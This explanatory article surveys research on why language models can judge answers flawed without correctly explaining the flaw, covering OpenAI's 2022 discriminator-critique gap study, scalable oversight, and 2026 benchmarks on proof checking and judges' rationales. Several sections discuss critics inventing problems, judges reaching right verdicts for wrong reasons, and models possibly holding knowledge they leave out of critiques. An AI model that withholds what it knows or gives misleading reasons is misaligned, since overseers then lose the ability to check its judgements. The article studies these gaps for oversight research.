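# The gap between detecting flaws and explaining them in language model critiques

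## What separates noticing a flaw from explaining it?

People use language models to write answers, code and proofs, and increasingly to check them. A model that checks an answer can give a verdict, which is a judgement, without reasons, that the answer is flawed or sound, or that one answer is better than another. It can also write a critique, which explains what is wrong with the answer. Models often do one of these tasks correctly and fail at the other. A model can correctly reject a wrong answer and then blame a step that is fine, and it can repair an error that it was unable to find.

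### One flawed answer and five tasks

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 reasoning traces, meaning the written steps by which a model reaches an answer, and labelled each one with the position of its first mistake. In one trace, Google's PaLM 2 model had to put four words in alphabetical order: hypochlorite, ponderosa, phone, credulity. It went roughly like this:

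1. The first letters are h, p, p and c.
2. So the order is credulity, then hypochlorite, then ponderosa and phone, with those last two still to settle.
3. The second letters of ponderosa and phone are o and h.
4. So phone comes before ponderosa, and the order is credulity, phone, ponderosa.
5. The answer is credulity, hypochlorite, phone, ponderosa.

Step 4 drops the word "hypochlorite". It reappears in step 5 with no explanation, so the final answer is right but the reasoning is broken.

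Five different tasks can start from this little problem, and most of them have a shortcut.

| Task | A right response here | A way to get there without understanding the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Producing an answer | The four words in order | PaLM 2 managed it with a broken step on the way |
| Giving a verdict on the trace | "Flawed" | Answer "flawed" every time |
| Locating the error | Step 4 | Pick one of the five steps at random |
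| Explaining the error | "Hypochlorite" is missing from the order in step 4 | Hardly any, short of a very lucky guess |
| Correcting the error | Credulity, hypochlorite, phone, ponderosa | Sort the words afresh and ignore the trace |

Whoever asks for a verdict has to specify whether it concerns the answer or the reasoning. If flawed reasoning reaches a correct answer, a checker who reads only the last line will call the work sound, which is true only of the answer.

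Success at one task does not guarantee success at the next, partly because some tasks are easier to get right by guessing. Of the 300 word-sorting traces that Tyen and colleagues labelled, 266 contain a mistake, so a checker that always answers "flawed" is right 89 percent of the time. The same traces average 11.7 steps, so a random guess at the faulty step is right about one time in twelve. Explanations have no short list of options to guess from. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that the checker understood the flaw, a correct location is better evidence, and a correct explanation is better still. Correction does not fit neatly into this sequence, because a checker that can redo the work does not need to find the flaw.

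Skill at solving problems doesn't guarantee skill at finding errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) describes models that do very well on mathematical word problems but struggle to locate the first wrong step in a student's solution. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), by contrast, three models judged the steps of their own solutions to hard, open-ended mathematics problems, and each judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had produced correctly. Approving every step would not produce this result, because a model that did so would score exactly its rate of correct steps. A higher score means that the model rejected more bad steps than good ones. However, the models were not asked to explain their judgments.

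*MolErr2Fix* (2025) tests models on detecting, locating, explaining and correcting errors in descriptions of molecules, and scores each task separately. For errors in sequences, detection scored 12.7 percent on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. The passages that models marked as wrong overlapped with the true ones by only 0.35 percent. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best performer, wrote explanations that scored about 43 percent for agreement in meaning with the experts' own, but its revisions of two of the error types scored under 4 percent. Newer models have long since overtaken o4-mini, so the differences between tasks now matter more than the scores themselves, and a single score for "finding errors" would have hidden those differences.

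### Knowing that something is wrong without knowing why

A correct verdict without an explanation may be a guess, but people also often reach such verdicts by sound methods.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a cat. A person recognises the cat at once and will almost never be wrong, but struggles to explain why it isn't a dog. Pointed ears and whiskers don't settle it, because plenty of dogs have pointed ears and dogs have whiskers too. The person may end up listing features that are in the photograph but weren't what led them to see a cat, since they had recognised it before looking for reasons. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a bus. It is easy to judge whether an image contains one, but hard to specify precisely why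 the judgement is correct.

Number theory gives a different kind of example, which doesn't rely on intuition. A whole number above 1 is composite if it has a factor other than 1 and itself. The obvious way to show that a number is composite is to find such a factor. Another way, for an odd number, is to show that it fails a test based on Fermat's theorem that if p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. LibreTexts' *Primality Tests* applies this test to 63, using 2^62.

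- 2^6 is 64, which is 63 + 1, so dividing it by 63 leaves a remainder of 1.
- 2^60 is 2^6 multiplied by itself ten times over, and 1 to the tenth power is 1, so the remainder is still 1.
- 2^62 is 2^60 times 4, so the remainder is 4.

If 63 were prime, dividing 2^62 by 63 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 4, so 63 is composite, but the calculation doesn't reveal any of its factors. Most people don't need the test for 63, since they can see that it is 7 times 9, but nobody can spot the factors of a three-hundred-digit number that way. Brent (2010), in *Uncertainty can be Better than Certainty*, reports that a refined version of the test takes less than a second on a number of that size, even on a modest computer, while finding the factors takes far longer by any known method.

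The person with the photograph judges reliably but can't say why. The mathematician has a complete and checkable reason, but it doesn't help anyone who wants the factors. Language models could plausibly be in either position. A model might register something off about an answer in a way that never reaches its written output. Or it might solve the problem itself, get a different result, and justifiably conclude that the given answer is wrong without knowing which step is faulty. It could also guess correctly by luck, so there are at least three routes to the same one-word verdict. Counting correct verdicts doesn't distinguish between these routes, which is why much of the evidence on this subject needs careful reading.

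### Why a verdict is not enough

The gap between noticing a flaw and explaining it would matter little if people could check models' answers themselves. Interest in critiques comes from a weakness in how developers train models.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking people which of two answers is better, and use them to train a reward model, which predicts human preference as a score. Finally, they apply reinforcement learning. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

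A language model can also supply scores. When asked whether an answer contains flaws, it assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no", which researchers can read directly. The verdict score is the probability of "yes" divided by the sum of the two. If a model puts 0.6 on "yes" and 0.2 on "no", with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75. Researchers can use this score to rank many answers from most to least suspect, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with any of them.

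All of this depends on somebody judging correctly in the first place. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives two examples of tasks where that is hard: finding every bug in a large body of code and finding every factual error in a long essay. Training on such judgements rewards answers that look good, including those with errors that people regularly miss. Bowkis and colleagues go further, arguing that human judgement is systematically wrong on some research tasks, so approval does not indicate correctness, and that the mistakes that remain after training for approval tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

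In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) asked human raters 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was being deceptive or an automated plan was unsafe. The most common answer in panels of three was right 62.5 percent of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, working alone, was right 65.3 percent of the time. The researchers deliberately chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so these figures shouldn't be taken for ordinary human accuracy, but human supervision is supposed to be the safeguard on questions of this kind.

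Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot reliably evaluate unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents two definitions that show how the emphasis has shifted. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues wrote about making good use of limited human oversight, which is mostly a concern about scarce time. By 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues were writing about systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. More hours of human attention would ease the first problem but do little for the second.

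Critiques are one proposed remedy. In the sorting trace, a supervisor can check the claim that "hypochlorite" is missing from step 4 by looking at step 4, without following every other step. Saunders and colleagues illustrate the principle with software, where confirming that a particular bug exists is easier than finding bugs. A good critique turns a hard evaluation into a narrow claim that a person can test without having to trust the model that wrote it. If the model gives only a verdict, the supervisor has to either believe it or redo the whole evaluation.

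Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the principle has limits. Some critiques are as hard to judge as the answers they address. For example, assessing an economic objection to a plan for dealing with climate change may require predicting the effects of climate change. Critics can also invent problems, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes of earlier work on summaries and code. A false but plausible complaint wastes the supervisor's time and may lead them to reject a good answer.

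### Two gaps, and exceptions to both

Models can therefore fall short in two ways. First, a model can separate good answers from bad ones more reliably than it can show a person what is wrong with the bad ones. Researchers call this the discriminator-critique gap, or CD gap, a term introduced in a 2022 OpenAI study. A discriminator is a model used to give verdicts or scores. Second, a model can be better at correcting errors than at finding them. Tyen and colleagues found that models could fix mistakes when told where they were but struggled to find them unaided.

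For oversight, the CD gap is the more troubling of the two. If a model's verdict reflects a real flaw that its critique leaves out, the supervisor never gets the information needed to check the verdict. The same measured gap can also arise when the verdict was a guess and the model had no such information to give. The two cases would need quite different remedies.

Neither gap appears in every case. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), where models review the code that describes computer hardware, 94 percent of the correct "buggy" verdicts came with an explanation that named the real defect, so any gap on that task is small. In the chemistry results above, o4-mini explained errors far better than it revised them, which runs against the second gap. *The Future of Facts* (2026) also points to documented cases in which models generate better than they verify, contrary to the usual assumption that checking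 is easier than producing.

The CD gap can also be negative, meaning that critiques do better than verdicts. Saunders and colleagues suggest that writing a critique may help a model judge the answer, much as working on paper helps a person. They also note that the measurement favours critiques when a person checks each one before it is used, because the verdict doesn't benefit from that person's judgement.

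Medical records show a similar gap between locating an error and judging whether there is one. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) covers 15 models that judged pairs of clinical notes, where one note in each pair contained an error. On one of the test sets, the evidence that models cited in the flawed note overlapped with the erroneous sentence 69 percent of the time on average, against 12.6 percent for random choice. Their verdicts were much less useful because most of the models had a strong tendency to report an error whether or not there was one. In the pairs they failed for this reason, they still picked out the right sentence in the flawed note about 70 percent of the time, but also reported an error in the sound note.

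## How was the gap first measured?

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published the first measurement of the discriminator-critique gap in June 2022. They had one model answer questions, judge the answers, and write critiques of them. They then compared how well its judgments and its critiques identified the good answers.

The researchers fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on all three tasks together, because they expected that a model able to detect a mistake in one task could also detect it in the others. If a strong model had given the verdicts and a weak one had written the critiques, the verdicts would probably have been more accurate, but the comparison wouldn't have shown whether a model notices flaws that it leaves unexplained.

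### One model, trained on every task

Most of the work used topic-based summarization, where the model summarizes the parts of a passage about one topic. The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly news. OpenAI contractors, known as labelers, wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries for over 2,000 passages.

One passage is a story about a quiet king who never gives orders and does every job himself. The closing words reveal that he is Steve, the player's character in the video game Minecraft. When asked for the story's setting, the model describes a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention the video game, and the corrected summary does.

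Labelers produced the training data in rounds. Once a model could answer questions, they criticized and revised its answers, and when a newer model could write critiques, they judged whether its critiques were valid and helpful. The final training set for summarization contained 31,279 verdicts, 15,277 critiques, 41,724 judgements of critiques and 14,323 revisions. Saunders and colleagues trained five models, which differed in ability, to imitate what the labelers had written.

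The verdicts in that set were inferred from labelers' critiques. An answer counted as flawed if a labeler wrote at least one critique of it, and labelers had to write one whenever they rated the answer below 7 out of 7. The model therefore learned to predict whether a labeler would find something to criticize, which isn't quite the same as whether the summary was wrong.

To get a verdict, the researchers gave the model the passage, the question and the answer, asked whether there were any critiques to make, and told it to write one if there were. They calculated the verdict score described earlier, Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No]), from the first word of the reply and called it the critiqueability score. The model therefore gave its verdict before writing any reasons. To get a critique, they made the reply begin with "Yes" and let the model continue, so it had to criticize even a perfect answer.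 They calculated a helpfulness score in the same way to estimate whether a given critique was any good.

In one randomly chosen sample, the model critiqued a summary of why Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, wanted a narrower view of human rights. The critiqueability score was 0.51, or about even odds. The model wrote five different critiques, all about the misspelling of "principles" as "principals". The labeler accepted the three that proposed the right spelling, which had helpfulness scores between 0.58 and 0.73, and rejected the two that proposed adding a letter to "principals", which scored below 0.16. The model was good at telling sensible spelling critiques from silly ones, but none of the five addressed what the summary said about Pompeo.

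### Four tasks with an answer key

Summaries have no answer key, so Saunders and colleagues added four synthetic tasks for which they could write an oracle, a program that determines whether an answer is right and whether a critique of it is valid. They picked tasks that most of their models could do, but with some difficulty, and where checking a critique is easier than checking the whole answer.

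| Task | What the model had to produce | What a valid critique had to name | Example of a valid critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | The sum of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | In 505579 + 900050 = 1505629, the sixth digit from the right should be 4 |
| 3-SAT | True or false for each variable, so that a logical formula holds | A clause that fails | "Not g, or f, or a" fails when g is true and f and a are false |
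| Alphabetizing | 18 words in order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order | "Evolve" should come after "estimate" |
| RACE | Answers to two multiple-choice questions about a passage | A wrong answer and the right option | The answer to question 2 should be A |

3-SAT is the least familiar of these. The formula is a list of clauses, each with three conditions, at least one of which must hold. Finding values that satisfy every clause can be very hard, but seeing that one clause fails is quick.

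The oracles also supplied the training data. Each model first trained on 100,000 correct solutions. It then trained on 100,000 verdicts, half of them on wrong answers, and on 50,000 critiques of those wrong answers. Each model wrote the answers that were judged and critiqued in its training data, so models of different sizes trained on different mistakes, whereas the summarization models all trained on the same dataset.

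### Putting verdicts and critiques on one scale

A verdict score is a number and a critique is text, so there is no obvious way to subtract one from the other. Saunders and colleagues therefore used both for the same task, best-of-N selection. They sampled N answers to a question, kept the one that a scoring method rated highest, and measured how good the kept answers were. This gives three quantities.

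- G is the average quality of a single answer from the generator, with no selection at all.
- D is the average quality after best-of-N by the discriminator, which keeps the answer with the lowest critiqueability score.
- C is the average quality after best-of-N by critique severity. The model writes a critique of each answer, a human or an oracle judges the critiques, and the answer with the least damaging one stays. An invalid critique does no damage.

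The CD gap is D minus C. D minus G measures how much selecting answers by the verdicts improves on unselected answers, and C minus G measures the same for the critiques. The main results use N = 2, the smallest number that allows a choice.

The study used best-of-N instead of simply counting correct verdicts, because accuracy is hard to compare between models whose answers are flawed at different rates. Labelers found fault with more than 85 percent of the answers from the weakest models and with less than 70 percent of those from the strongest. A discriminator that calls nearly everything flawed would therefore be much more accurate on the weak models' answers, though it judges them no better. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores and needs no threshold between "flawed" and "sound".

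Accuracy also rewards a discriminator for recognizing hard questions. If hard questions usually get bad answers, the discriminator can predict "flawed" mostly from the question. This doesn't help when all N answers respond to the same question. The method also suits reward models that only compare answers and don't label them as flawed, and it gives a rough idea of how useful a score would be as a training signal without the need to train a model on it.

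The researchers tried three measures of the selected answers' quality: ratings from 1 to 7, the share of answers with no flaws, and the win rate. The win rate is how often the selected answer beats an ordinary one from the same generator, with ties counting as half a win. On that scale, G is 50 percent by definition, and D and C cannot exceed 1 − 1/(2N).

If the rival is drawn at random from the same N answers, then one time in N it is the answer the selector kept, which is a tie and counts as half a win. A perfect selector wins the rest of the time, so the ceiling is (1 − 1/N) + 1/(2N), or 1 − 1/(2N). That is 75 percent for two answers and about 94 percent for eight. In practice, labelers marked some pairs of summaries as equally good, so even human selection fell short of 75 percent.

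### A worked example with two answers

The numbers in this example don't come from any experiment. Suppose a generator answers correctly 60 percent of the time and gives two independent answers to each question. Both are right in 36 percent of pairs (0.6 × 0.6) and both are wrong in 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4). The other 48 percent are mixed, with one right answer and one wrong one.

Selection matters only in the mixed pairs. Suppose the discriminator picks the right answer in 80 percent of them, and selection by critiques does so in 65 percent. Selecting by the discriminator's verdicts then gives a right answer 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.80 = 74.4 percent of the time. Selecting by critiques gives one 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.65 = 67.2 percent of the time, so the CD gap is 7.2 points.

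| Way of selecting | Right in mixed pairs | Right overall | Share of the possible gain | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| Critiques | 65% | 67.2% | 30% | 53.6% |
| Verdicts | 80% | 74.4% | 60% | 57.2% |
| Perfect selector | 100% | 84% | 100% | 62% |

The win rates come from a formula that Saunders and colleagues give for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. The formula subtracts the generator's own accuracy from the accuracy after selection, adds 1 and halves the result, so the gap of 7.2 points in accuracy becomes 3.6 points in win rate. Comparing gaps from different experiments requires knowing which unit each one uses.

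The gap also depends on how many pairs are mixed, with one right answer and one wrong. Here it is 48 percent of 15 points, or 7.2 points. If the generator were right 95 percent of the time, only 9.5 percent of pairs would be mixed, and the same discriminator and critiques would produce a gap of 1.4 points, even though the critiques would be no better. A very weak generator would also shrink the gap, because nearly all its pairs would contain two wrong answers.

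A figure of 65 percent in mixed pairs also makes the critiques look better than they are. Suppose the human or oracle accepts only true complaints, and a coin flip decides any pair without an accepted complaint. A critic that names a real flaw in only 30 percent of the wrong answers will then pick correctly in 65 percent of pairs, which is those 30 percent plus half of the 70 percent where its critique missed the problem.

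### Where verdicts won and where critiques did

In the experiments, selecting by verdicts and selecting by critiques both beat taking a single answer, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. The CD gap was positive for summarization and 3-SAT, meaning verdicts did better than critiques, and negative for addition and RACE. For summarization, the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. The appendix also reports a negative gap for alphabetizing, which the main text omits from its list of results.

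Saunders and colleagues suspected that the negative gaps come from the outside check mentioned earlier, which helps the critiques but not the verdicts.

In a mixed pair from the addition task, the discriminator has to give the wrong sum a higher critiqueability score than the right one, without help. For C, the model writes a complaint about each sum, and the oracle then throws out every false complaint. The model therefore loses nothing by attacking the correct sum, however confidently, and a hesitant complaint about the wrong sum counts in full if it is true. This lets the model "try out" a critique it has little confidence in, because the oracle decides which complaint to believe.

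Random guessing could explain some of this on RACE but hardly any of it on addition. If one of the two RACE answers is wrong, guessing which one and which of the three other options is correct succeeds one time in six. Guessing the one wrong digit in a seven-digit sum and its correct value succeeds one time in 63, so the models' complaints on addition must have been at least partly informed. On RACE, critiquing came close to the oracle's own performance, and the hard part was knowing when to critique, which the oracle takes over when it checks the complaints.

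C is too generous as a measure of what the model can do alone, but it may be about right as a measure of a model working with a competent person. The researchers called the effect a genuine advantage of having a human in the loop. They expected it to shrink in very capable models, which should learn to judge critiques for themselves because the task is fairly simple. They also thought verdicts would do better than critiques on the three negative tasks if the model had to judge its own critiques, but they didn't test this and hadn't trained the synthetic-task models to judge critiques.

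Although 3-SAT is a toy problem, it provides the study's cleanest evidence that a positive gap can exist. The oracle's labels are exact, and verdicts still outperformed C even though C had the oracle's help, as it did on the addition task.

The gap is much weaker evidence that the model had spotted a particular failed clause and kept quiet about it. If a discriminator gives each of ten clauses an independent 10 percent chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10), so "flawed" is a sensible verdict. Yet any single clause the model names will be the wrong one nine times out of ten. The model can combine small suspicions about many clauses to reach a verdict, but it has to pick one clause for a critique, so it has little to tell its supervisor beyond the verdict.

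Saunders and colleagues read their result on summaries as a sign that models may have relevant knowledge they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques". That could be right, but the subtraction can't establish it. A model can also reach a good verdict on a summary in other ways, such as by recognizing a labeler's writing style.

The same difficulty comes up wherever researchers subtract what a system can explain from what it can predict. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, did this for people's preferences in stories, code, proofs and other work. They compared a model trained directly on people's choices with one restricted to criteria that can be put into words or code. The unrestricted model predicted the choices better in every field. The researchers called the difference a gap rather than tacit knowledge because they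 had ruled out some competing explanations but had not shown directly what the difference consisted of.

### Eight critiques, or no human

The basic version of C gives the model one attempt at a critique, which may be poor by chance. Unlike D, it also involves a human. Saunders and colleagues tested four variants on the summaries to see how much these choices mattered.

| Variant | Critiques written per answer | Who or what judges the answer |
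|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | A human rates the critique's validity and severity |
| C_8 | 8, of which the model submits the one with the best helpfulness score | A human rates that one critique |
| C_h8 | 8, all submitted | A human goes by the most severe valid critique |
| C_m | 1 | The model's own helpfulness score |
| C_m8 | 8, of which the model keeps the one with the best helpfulness score | The model's own helpfulness score |

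Extra attempts helped when a human did the judging. C_8 did better than C, and C_h8 did better still. So part of the original gap came from the model having only one try, and some of the eight critiques were useful but did not get the top helpfulness score. Even with C_h8, where a person could read eight critiques of each summary, people seemed to choose between summaries less well than the discriminator did with a one-word verdict.

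That result makes it harder to attribute the summarization gap to bad luck in sampling. It doesn't show whether the model could have named the missing flaw on a ninth or hundredth attempt, or couldn't have described it at all.

C_m, which removes the human check, performed about as well as C, so the check seems to have added little on this task. There is no sign of the large advantage that the oracle probably gave on addition and RACE. Going from one critique to eight without a human (C_m to C_m8) brought no clear benefit, although it may have helped the larger models a bit. The measurements were noisy. The helpfulness score also had a weakness here, because the model had learned to judge whether a critique was valid and helpful but not how serious the flaw was. A valid complaint about a misspelling could therefore count as heavily against a summary as one about an invented fact.

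The researchers also raised N, the number of answers to choose from, with one critique per answer. Choosing among four answers by critique severity was consistently better than choosing between two. Choosing among eight was possibly worse than choosing among four, though again the data were noisy. A plausible reason for such a reversal is that a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad answer whose flaw the critique missed, and selecting by severity favors that answer. The researchers concluded that their critique models do not make robust discriminators.

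### How far to trust the summarization result

The measurements on summaries use human ratings as the ground truth, although another experiment in the same study gave Saunders and colleagues good evidence that those ratings miss a lot.

Labelers wrote down every flaw they could find in a summary, some working alone and others with eight critiques from the best model. Those working alone found something to criticize in 54 percent of the model's summaries, compared with 78 percent for those who saw critiques. In another set of summaries, labelers had deliberately planted a flaw that was hard to detect and recorded what it was. Readers found the planted flaw 27 percent of the time without critiques and 45 percent of the time with them.

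The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71 percent of the assisted readers' critiques valid, compared with 73 percent of the unassisted readers' critiques, so the extra criticisms didn't come simply from people accepting whatever the model suggested. Still, the researchers could not rule out that a misleading critique of a good summary sometimes passed for a good critique of a poor one. When several labelers compared the same answers, or the same critiques, they agreed only about 75 percent of the time.

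If labelers miss flaws at random, their mistakes add noise to the comparison between D and C. Systematic mistakes are worse because they can bias it. The discriminator learned from the same pool of labelers whose ratings later decided which summaries were better, so it could score well by predicting their habits, including their blind spots. A critique that pointed out a real flaw labelers tend to overlook might get no credit. This would widen the CD gap even if the model had no hidden knowledge of errors, and the study's results don't show by how much.

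The task was also too easy to be a proper test of oversight. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that people understand summaries well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate one. A former colleague of the team introduced the results on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, and included a random sample. The summary in it covers a 1997 cricket tournament and names the three national teams, and the critique is that it should mention who won. That is a reasonable suggestion, but the summary isn't wrong, and a longer summary is not always better. The commentator found the sample typical and not very satisfying, but still thought the study was probably the best published example at the time of AI helping people to evaluate AI.

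Saunders and colleagues expected the CD gap to be harder to close on difficult, realistic tasks than on their synthetic ones. They also acknowledged that their approach assumes a model can put its reasons into words. Where it can't, the gap might remain large even after much effort to close it.

Finally, the models learned only by imitation, without reinforcement learning. Saunders and colleagues noted that their model was therefore unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written. They measured the 2022 gap in critics that had never been rewarded for naming a real flaw. Later, in OpenAI's successor study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a critic based on GPT-4 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and had it critique computer code instead of summaries. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains critics with reinforcement learning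 in two stages.

They also partly addressed the problem of unreliable ratings by having contractors insert subtle bugs into model-written code and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. Raters could then check whether a critique mentioned the known bug. Raters agreed more often when they had such a description, and critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse.

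## How often do current models reach the right verdict for a wrong reason?

Three studies from 2026 also check critiques against known flaws, but these flaws weren't planted like OpenAI's inserted bugs. In each study, people judged an answer and wrote their reasons, a language model judged the same answer, and a second model compared the first model's reasons with the people's. Researchers can then check each correct verdict and count those with bad reasons, which best-of-N selection doesn't allow.

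Two strong models from 2025 gave flawed critiques in 26 and 34 percent of their correct verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers. For mathematical proofs, one leading model may have had a wrong reason for anywhere from none to half of its correct rejections, and its published scores don't narrow that range. In both settings, lucky guessing alone would produce some correct verdicts with wrong reasons.

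### Marking each proof check twice

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can check university-level proofs. Its VerifierBench collection contains 888 proofs written by language models, for problems from undergraduate and doctoral exams, textbooks and a student contest. To find proofs that are hard to judge, the researchers had a smaller model check each candidate several times and kept those on which its verdicts varied, so models would probably do better on an ordinary sample of proofs.

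Reviewers with doctoral-level training in mathematics read each proof from beginning to end. They recorded the first fatal error, meaning one that breaks the whole argument, and any recoverable errors before it, such as a slip in notation, and explained what was wrong. They kept reading past the first mistake because models' proofs often contain a minor error some way before the fatal one.

One proof is meant to show that the circle is the shortest smooth closed curve around a given area. It shows that a shortest curve would have to be a circle, and concludes that the circle is the shortest. That follows only if a shortest curve exists, which the proof never shows. The reviewer marked this gap, in step 9, as fatal. Step 5 also mixes up two sign conventions, but that error is recoverable.

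The model under test sees the problem and the proof. It writes an assessment and a list of errors, which it leaves empty if it accepts the proof. Kong and colleagues first score the verdict alone. They then have gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, compare the critique with the reviewer's notes, and they call this second model a meta-verifier. A complaint matches if it concerns the same step, gives essentially the same reason and has support in the text of the proof. The meta-verifier assigns one of four levels, which would work like this for the circle proof:

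| Critique | Level | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Names the gap in step 9 and the slip in step 5 | Exact match | 1 |
| Names the gap in step 9 only | Basic match | 0.75 |
| Rejects the proof, but only because of step 5 | Poor match | 0.5 |
| Accepts the proof | Wrong polarity | 0 |

A critique that rejects the proof for a mistake it doesn't contain would also earn 0.5.

Human experts agreed with the meta-verifier 96.7 percent of the time. The job is fairly easy with the reviewer's notes. When gpt-oss-120b had to check the proofs without the notes, it rejected only 38.7 percent of the flawed ones.

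The true positive rate is the share of valid proofs that a model accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of invalid proofs that it rejects. Counting a rejection only when the model gives a correct reason lowers the true negative rate by an average of 12.3 points across eleven models. For GPT-5.5-xhigh, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting, the rate falls from 73.3% to 55.1%. The true positive rate barely changes, because a model that accepts a valid proof has no errors to explain.

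### What a drop of 18 points means

GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 73.3 percent of the flawed proofs. Its average mark was 55.1 percent, which is not the share of proofs whose flaw it explained correctly, because a rejection earns at least half credit whatever its reason. The 18.2-point difference between the two figures therefore doesn't measure how often it was right for the wrong reason.

A rejection loses half a mark if its reason is poor, and a quarter if its reason is a basic match, which finds the main problem but misses a smaller one or adds a minor false complaint. If all the lost marks came from poor reasons, GPT-5.5-xhigh would have rejected 36.4 percent of the flawed proofs for a poor reason, which is half of its rejections. If they all came from basic matches, it would have given no poor reasons, and nearly all of its rejections would have been basic matches. The published averages are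 consistent with either case or any mix of the two.

Of the eleven models, only GPT-5.5-high has a drop too large for basic matches to explain. It rejected 73.8 percent of the flawed proofs but scored 53.6 once reasons counted. If every rejection had been a basic match, which loses a quarter of a mark, it would have scored 55.4. Some rejections must therefore have lost more, which means the model rejected at least 7 percent of the flawed proofs for a poor reason.

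By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 missed most of the flaws, but when it rejected a flawed proof, it usually gave a reason close to the reviewer's. It rejected only 37.9 percent of the flawed proofs, and its score with reasons was 35.0. It can have rejected at most 5.8 percent of the flawed proofs for a poor reason, which is about 15 percent of its rejections.

### Reasons for preferring one answer

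An error in a proof has a definite location, but language-model judges often face looser questions, such as which of two answers people would prefer. Two studies from teams at Alibaba examine the reasons these judges give. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Binghai Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how many of the human experts' reasons a model recovers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Zongqi Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts models' critiques into sound and flawed ones.

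Both teams use HelpSteer3, a collection of answer pairs in which experts chose the better answer and explained why. Binghai Wang and colleagues took 250 pairs from each of four areas: code, general conversation, science and technology, and multilingual tasks. They had GPT-5 break the experts' comments into separate, concrete reasons and discard vague remarks, such as that one answer was better overall. They kept pairs with three to seven reasons.

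The model under test lists its own reasons in order of importance and then picks an answer. The list has a fixed length, for example five, so that a model can't improve its score by listing everything it can think of. Another model scores how well the listed reasons match the human ones, from 0 for no match to 1 for a complete match. Each reason can count only once, which stops a single broad complaint from matching several specific ones. The researchers call the resulting measure rationale consistency:

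RC = (1/N) × the sum over all pairs of S/H

N is the number of pairs. For each pair, H is the number of human reasons, and S is the highest total score of any one-to-one matching of reasons.

In one pair, the experts had three complaints about a story, including a confusing use of the name Hinata. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash mentioned a "Hinata dragon" but didn't explain why it was a problem. It earned 0.25 for that complaint and missed the other two, so its score for the pair was 0.25/3, or 8.3 percent, even though it picked the same story as the experts.

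In another pair, the user asked for ads for something called Tips, with the message of playing your game in advance to relieve stress, and added "count limit 100". The experts preferred answer B. They noted that answer A never names the product, uses hashtags and runs over 100 characters, and that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose B. o3 recovered three of the four points, missing only the hashtags, while o3-mini recovered none. o3-mini's critique listed B's emoji and clearly labeled options as strengths, and mentioned B's heading, which describes the ads as under 100 characters. The critique contains no sign that o3-mini counted the characters in either answer.

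Even the best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. The human lists average 4.37 reasons, so the best models recovered fewer than two per pair. Accuracy in choosing the better answer did not reliably predict rationale consistency. o3-mini chose about as accurately as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower.

A score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60 percent of the verdicts lacked a good reason. The average includes wrong verdicts as well as right ones, and a judge can have a good reason without recovering the whole list. Someone who noticed only that A's ads were too long would score 0.25 on the advertising pair, but that is a good reason to choose B. The list also includes a fault in B, which no one needs to mention to justify choosing B.

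Binghai Wang and colleagues call correct judgements with incorrect reasons "deceptive alignment". AI safety researchers usually reserve that term for a model that behaves well during training to pursue other goals later. Rationale consistency doesn't measure intentions, and o3-mini seems to have taken a shortcut in the advertising example, since nothing there suggests deceit.

Zongqi Wang and colleagues come closer to counting correct verdicts with wrong reasons. They study generative reward models, which write reasons before they score or compare answers, and general-purpose models in the same role. Among correct preferences, the share with a flawed critique was 26.10 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.24 percent for a version of RM-R1, a small model trained specifically as a judge.

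In one example, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. The human critic prefers the first and calls the second historically inaccurate, for instance because it blames the revolution mainly on the weakness of Louis XVI. The model also prefers the first answer, but it calls both factually correct and praises the first for its structure.

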